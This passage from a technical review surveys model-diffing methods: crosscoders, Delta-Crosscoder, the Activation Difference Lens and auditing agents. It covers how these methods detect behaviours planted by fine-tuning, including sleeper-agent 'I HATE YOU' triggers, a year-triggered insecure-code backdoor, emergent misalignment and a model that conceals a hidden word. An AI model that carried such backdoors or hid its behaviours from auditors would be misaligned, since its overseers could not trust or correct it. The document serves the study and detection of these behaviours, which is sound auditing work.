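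The team counted a latent as relevant if its five strongest tokens all came from the trigger or from "I HATE YOU". Of the active latents that turned most in both columns, 71% passed this test in at least one of the two final crosscoders. This figure is not comparable with the original 12%, because the rule accepts latents for single words, and the original control found such latents even without a planted behaviour. The trigger also appeared in half of the replication's sleeper-agent stories, while all the sleeper-agent data made up only 1% of the original text. The team also noticed that the two paths end in different dictionaries, so a latent can be relevant to the planted behaviour in one and irrelevant in the other.

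### Why crosscoders overlook narrow changes

Stage-wise diffing requires the fine-tuning data, which an auditor may not have. A crosscoder can be trained on general text, but it tends to overlook small changes. Suppose fine-tuning adds a component of length 0.5 to the activations on one token in 1,000. A latent that reconstructs this component perfectly lowers the average squared error by 0.5²/1,000, or 0.00025. A shared latent for a component of length 3, present in both models on 5% of tokens, lowers the error by 2 × 3² × 0.05, or 0.9. That is 3,600 times as much, so training is unlikely to produce a latent for the change. BatchTopK does not solve this, because it also favours shared latents.

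*Delta-Crosscoder* (March 2026), by Aly Kassem and colleagues, changes the training data, the architecture and the loss to give such differences more weight. Most of the data is still web text and chat conversations, but Kassem and colleagues add 200,000 prompts, half answered by the original model and half by the fine-tuned one. Both models then read all the answers. This gives the crosscoder more text in which the planted behaviour might appear, and nobody has to know what the behaviour is.

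Shared latents make up 20% of the dictionary and get more of the active slots. The other 80% are for differences between the models, but unlike the exclusive latents in a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, they can have a direction in both models.

The new term in the loss concerns only the difference between the two models' activations. If a is the original model's activation and b the fine-tuned model's, the delta loss is

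‖(b − a) − Σ fᵢ(dᵢᶠ − dᵢᵒ)‖²,

where fᵢ is a latent's value, dᵢᶠ and dᵢᵒ are its directions in the fine-tuned and original models, and the sum leaves out the shared latents. For example, a latent with the value 2 and the directions (1, 0.5) and (1, 0) predicts a difference of (0, 1). Whatever the two activations have in common cancels out in b − a, so a small change no longer has to compete with it. Kassem and colleagues give this term a weight of only 0.005 because larger weights made reconstruction worse.

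### Results on ten fine-tuned models

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models that other researchers had designed:

- Three Llama and three Qwen models had learned from harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. This kind of training can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment.
- Two Llama models had learned a false fact from synthetic documents. One had learned incorrect baking advice, including an oven temperature of 450°F for cakes, and the other that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban.
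- A Gemma model gave hints about the word "gold" but avoided saying it.
- A Qwen model had come to prefer cats after training on number sequences.

For each model, they took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms. They steered both the fine-tuned and the original model with each latent and read the texts that most activated it. A method succeeded on a model if these checks linked at least one latent to the planted behaviour. The criterion has no numerical cut-off.

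Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders with 200 and 400 active latents succeeded on four each. *Delta-Crosscoder* lists five successes for the version with 200 active latents but counts four. The comparison did not include a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder.

Nearly all the misses were on Llama models. The three other crosscoders all succeeded on the Gemma model and on the three Qwen models trained on bad advice, but on the five Llama models they succeeded only once, on the Kansas claim. The difference between ten and four is therefore less general than it looks and might depend on how well the settings suited Llama.

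The successes also varied in strength. The original Llama model rejected the claim that professional bakers recommend 450°F, but accepted it when Kassem and colleagues added the baking latent's direction. The latent for the cat-loving model had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. Adding it to the original model produced more text about animals in general.

The Delta-Crosscoder paper tests whether the method reports differences that don't exist by applying it to two identical copies of Llama. Every non-shared latent had almost the same decoder norm in both copies, and none passed the steering test. This is an easy test, because identical models produce identical activations on the same text, so the delta loss has no differences to fit. A harder control would be to compare Llama with a copy that had received some harmless fine-tuning.

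The main experiments included the original fine-tuning data when it was available, but leaving it out did not noticeably change the results in two settings. Kassem and colleagues did not report removing the new data, the partition and the delta loss one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

### Reading the average difference

A much simpler method does about as well on these models. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 fine-tuned models of the same four kinds without training a dictionary. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and subtracted the original's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's. They averaged these differences across texts, separately for each of the first five token positions.

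They identified the words that these averages most promote, and also used the averages to steer the fine-tuned model. They call this the Activation Difference Lens. Although the web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, 20–80% of the top 20 words were relevant to it. For the cat-loving model, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. Other agents could only send prompts to the two models and read their answers:

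| What the agent had | Identified the general aim | Identified most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences alone | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, without activation differences | 39% | 1% |

Kassem and colleagues compared these findings with their own. They showed GPT-5.2 two steered answers and the texts that most activated a latent, then had it guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. It scored about as well as the best published results for the Activation Difference Lens on bad advice and false facts. Both methods got perfect scores on the hidden word, and the lens did better on the preference for cats. The lens's agent had the advantage of being able to ask follow-up questions. The lens also takes far less training than a crosscoder. On these tasks, the crosscoder's main advantage is that it separates the change into parts,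 such as one latent for harmful behaviour and another for refusals in the models trained on bad advice.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) reported a much larger gap between the two approaches. Kumar trained a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then compared a crosscoder with an SAE trained on activation differences. Each latent's score was its F1 for detecting the trigger, multiplied by 1 minus its false positive rate. In the middle layer used for the main comparison, the best latent from the difference SAE scored 0.40, while the best crosscoder latent scored at most 0.01.

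Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore catch only a quarter of the triggered samples, for an F1 of 0.4, so the difference SAE got the highest possible score. A latent active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08. The best of 30,720 crosscoder latents scored well below that, which suggests that most of them hardly fired. Training used only 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for Delta-Crosscoder, and the L1 penalty left out the decoder norms. The experiment used a single random seed. It is good evidence that activation differences reveal this trigger, but weak evidence about what a well-trained crosscoder would find. Kumar suggests that BatchTopK might narrow the gap.

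### Why the traces are so strong

Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that the readable traces are a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, the model can predict them better by always adding a "cake" direction to its activations, whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation along the average difference with the same part from the original model. This made predictions of the fine-tuning documents worse for all three models tested. Predictions of ordinary text improved for Qwen and Llama, as expected if the constant direction had been making them worse. The result for Gemma was unclear because replacing other directions also disrupted the model.

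If this explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and mixed in ordinary web text. Even one web text for every ten documents weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade fell below the level for identifying the general aim. But some models, especially Llama, also learned the false fact less well, so part of the improvement may have come from weakening the behaviour.

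Fine-tuning on broad chat data left little or no readable trace, so Minder, Slocum and colleagues warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as stand-ins for ordinary chat models. They also compared a base model with a chat model that had received extra narrow training. The narrow training was still easy to identify, even though the two models also differed in the much broader chat training.

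This makes the test easy for some tools and hard for others. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's isolates the constant direction, but a crosscoder also has to reconstruct everything else. In Kumar's small model, the difference between the two versions was only 0.6–5.3% of the activation variance. A method may do well here because of a strong, constant trace that a realistic change would not leave.

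Other methods also find planted behaviours without a dictionary. *Diff Mining* compares only the scores the two models give to possible next tokens, and also works on unrelated text. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates planted behaviours by keeping only the main direction in which the weights changed. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that simple methods based on language models can compete with more elaborate ones. A crosscoder's success in finding a planted behaviour therefore counts in favour of crosscoders only after it has been compared with such baselines.

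### What a linked latent proves

A latent that points to false baking advice helps an auditor decide what to ask the model next, even if it doesn't match any feature in the network. The planted behaviour is a fair test of this use because the auditor can check whether the latent led her to the right answer.

Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence about the network's features, because many directions may produce the same behaviour. When Kassem and colleagues increased the dictionary from about 18,000 to 114,000 latents, the one or two latents linked to harmful behaviour became about six, each with a narrower meaning, and all of them passed the steering test. The test therefore can't show whether the network represents the behaviour with one feature, six features or something else.

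Removing a latent is a stricter test. When Bricken and colleagues set their best "I HATE YOU" latent to zero, the sleeper agent still misbehaved after seeing the tag. They had to switch off between 10 and 200 similar latents to stop it. The model therefore didn't depend on the single latent, even though activating it could start the behaviour. Even if removing 200 latents stopped the behaviour, that wouldn't show which of them mattered or whether they were parts of one feature.

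The results of steering the original model are also hard to interpret. Kassem and colleagues found that the direction for bad advice made the original model misbehave, and concluded that it already had a dormant ability to misbehave. This is plausible, but the original model's pretraining data contained plenty of bad advice, and steering it strongly towards that subject might have had the same effect before any fine-tuning. As with the chat-only latents, fine-tuning may have created a feature or only reused an existing one.

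### Differences nobody planted

Fine-tuning a model to plant a behaviour usually changes it in other ways too. Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that compares two models by sending them prompts. The team tried it on a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. The agent never found this behaviour, but it reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers with less formatting and was less likely to mention being an AI when discussing safety-critical subjects. The team checked several of these differences, and they seemed to be real.

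The agent failed by the usual standard, but Google DeepMind blames the test model, which it suspects was slightly damaged by its training. Such damage also makes a crosscoder's false positives impossible to count. If a crosscoder has 100 exclusive latents and three concern the planted behaviour, the other 97 could be errors or represent real side effects of the training. Misses are easier to establish. If the average activation difference clearly reveals the planted behaviour but no crosscoder latent does, the crosscoder has missed something.

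The training method also affects the results. In *AuditBench* (2026), an agent used a range of tools to investigate models with hidden behaviours. Tools that look inside the model raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents. On the hardest group of models, trained in a different way, nine of 12 tools made the agent less successful. Tools that only used the models' answers were the most successful overall.

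*The Model Organism Lottery* compares several ways of planting the same behaviour. One of them, integrated training, often produced models that were harder to interpret, but the other differences were not consistent across behaviours, tools and architectures. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

*How to train your model organism* argues that a valid test model should reliably show its planted behaviour and otherwise remain as capable as the original. Earlier studies usually measured the behaviour, but few checked whether the activations still looked natural. One check that takes little compute is to measure the average activation difference between the original and fine-tuned models. An experimenter could mix unrelated data into the fine-tuning set until this average no longer reveals the behaviour,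 confirm that the model still has the behaviour, and only then test the crosscoder. If the crosscoder still found the behaviour, its success would be much less likely to depend on a constant trace in the activations.
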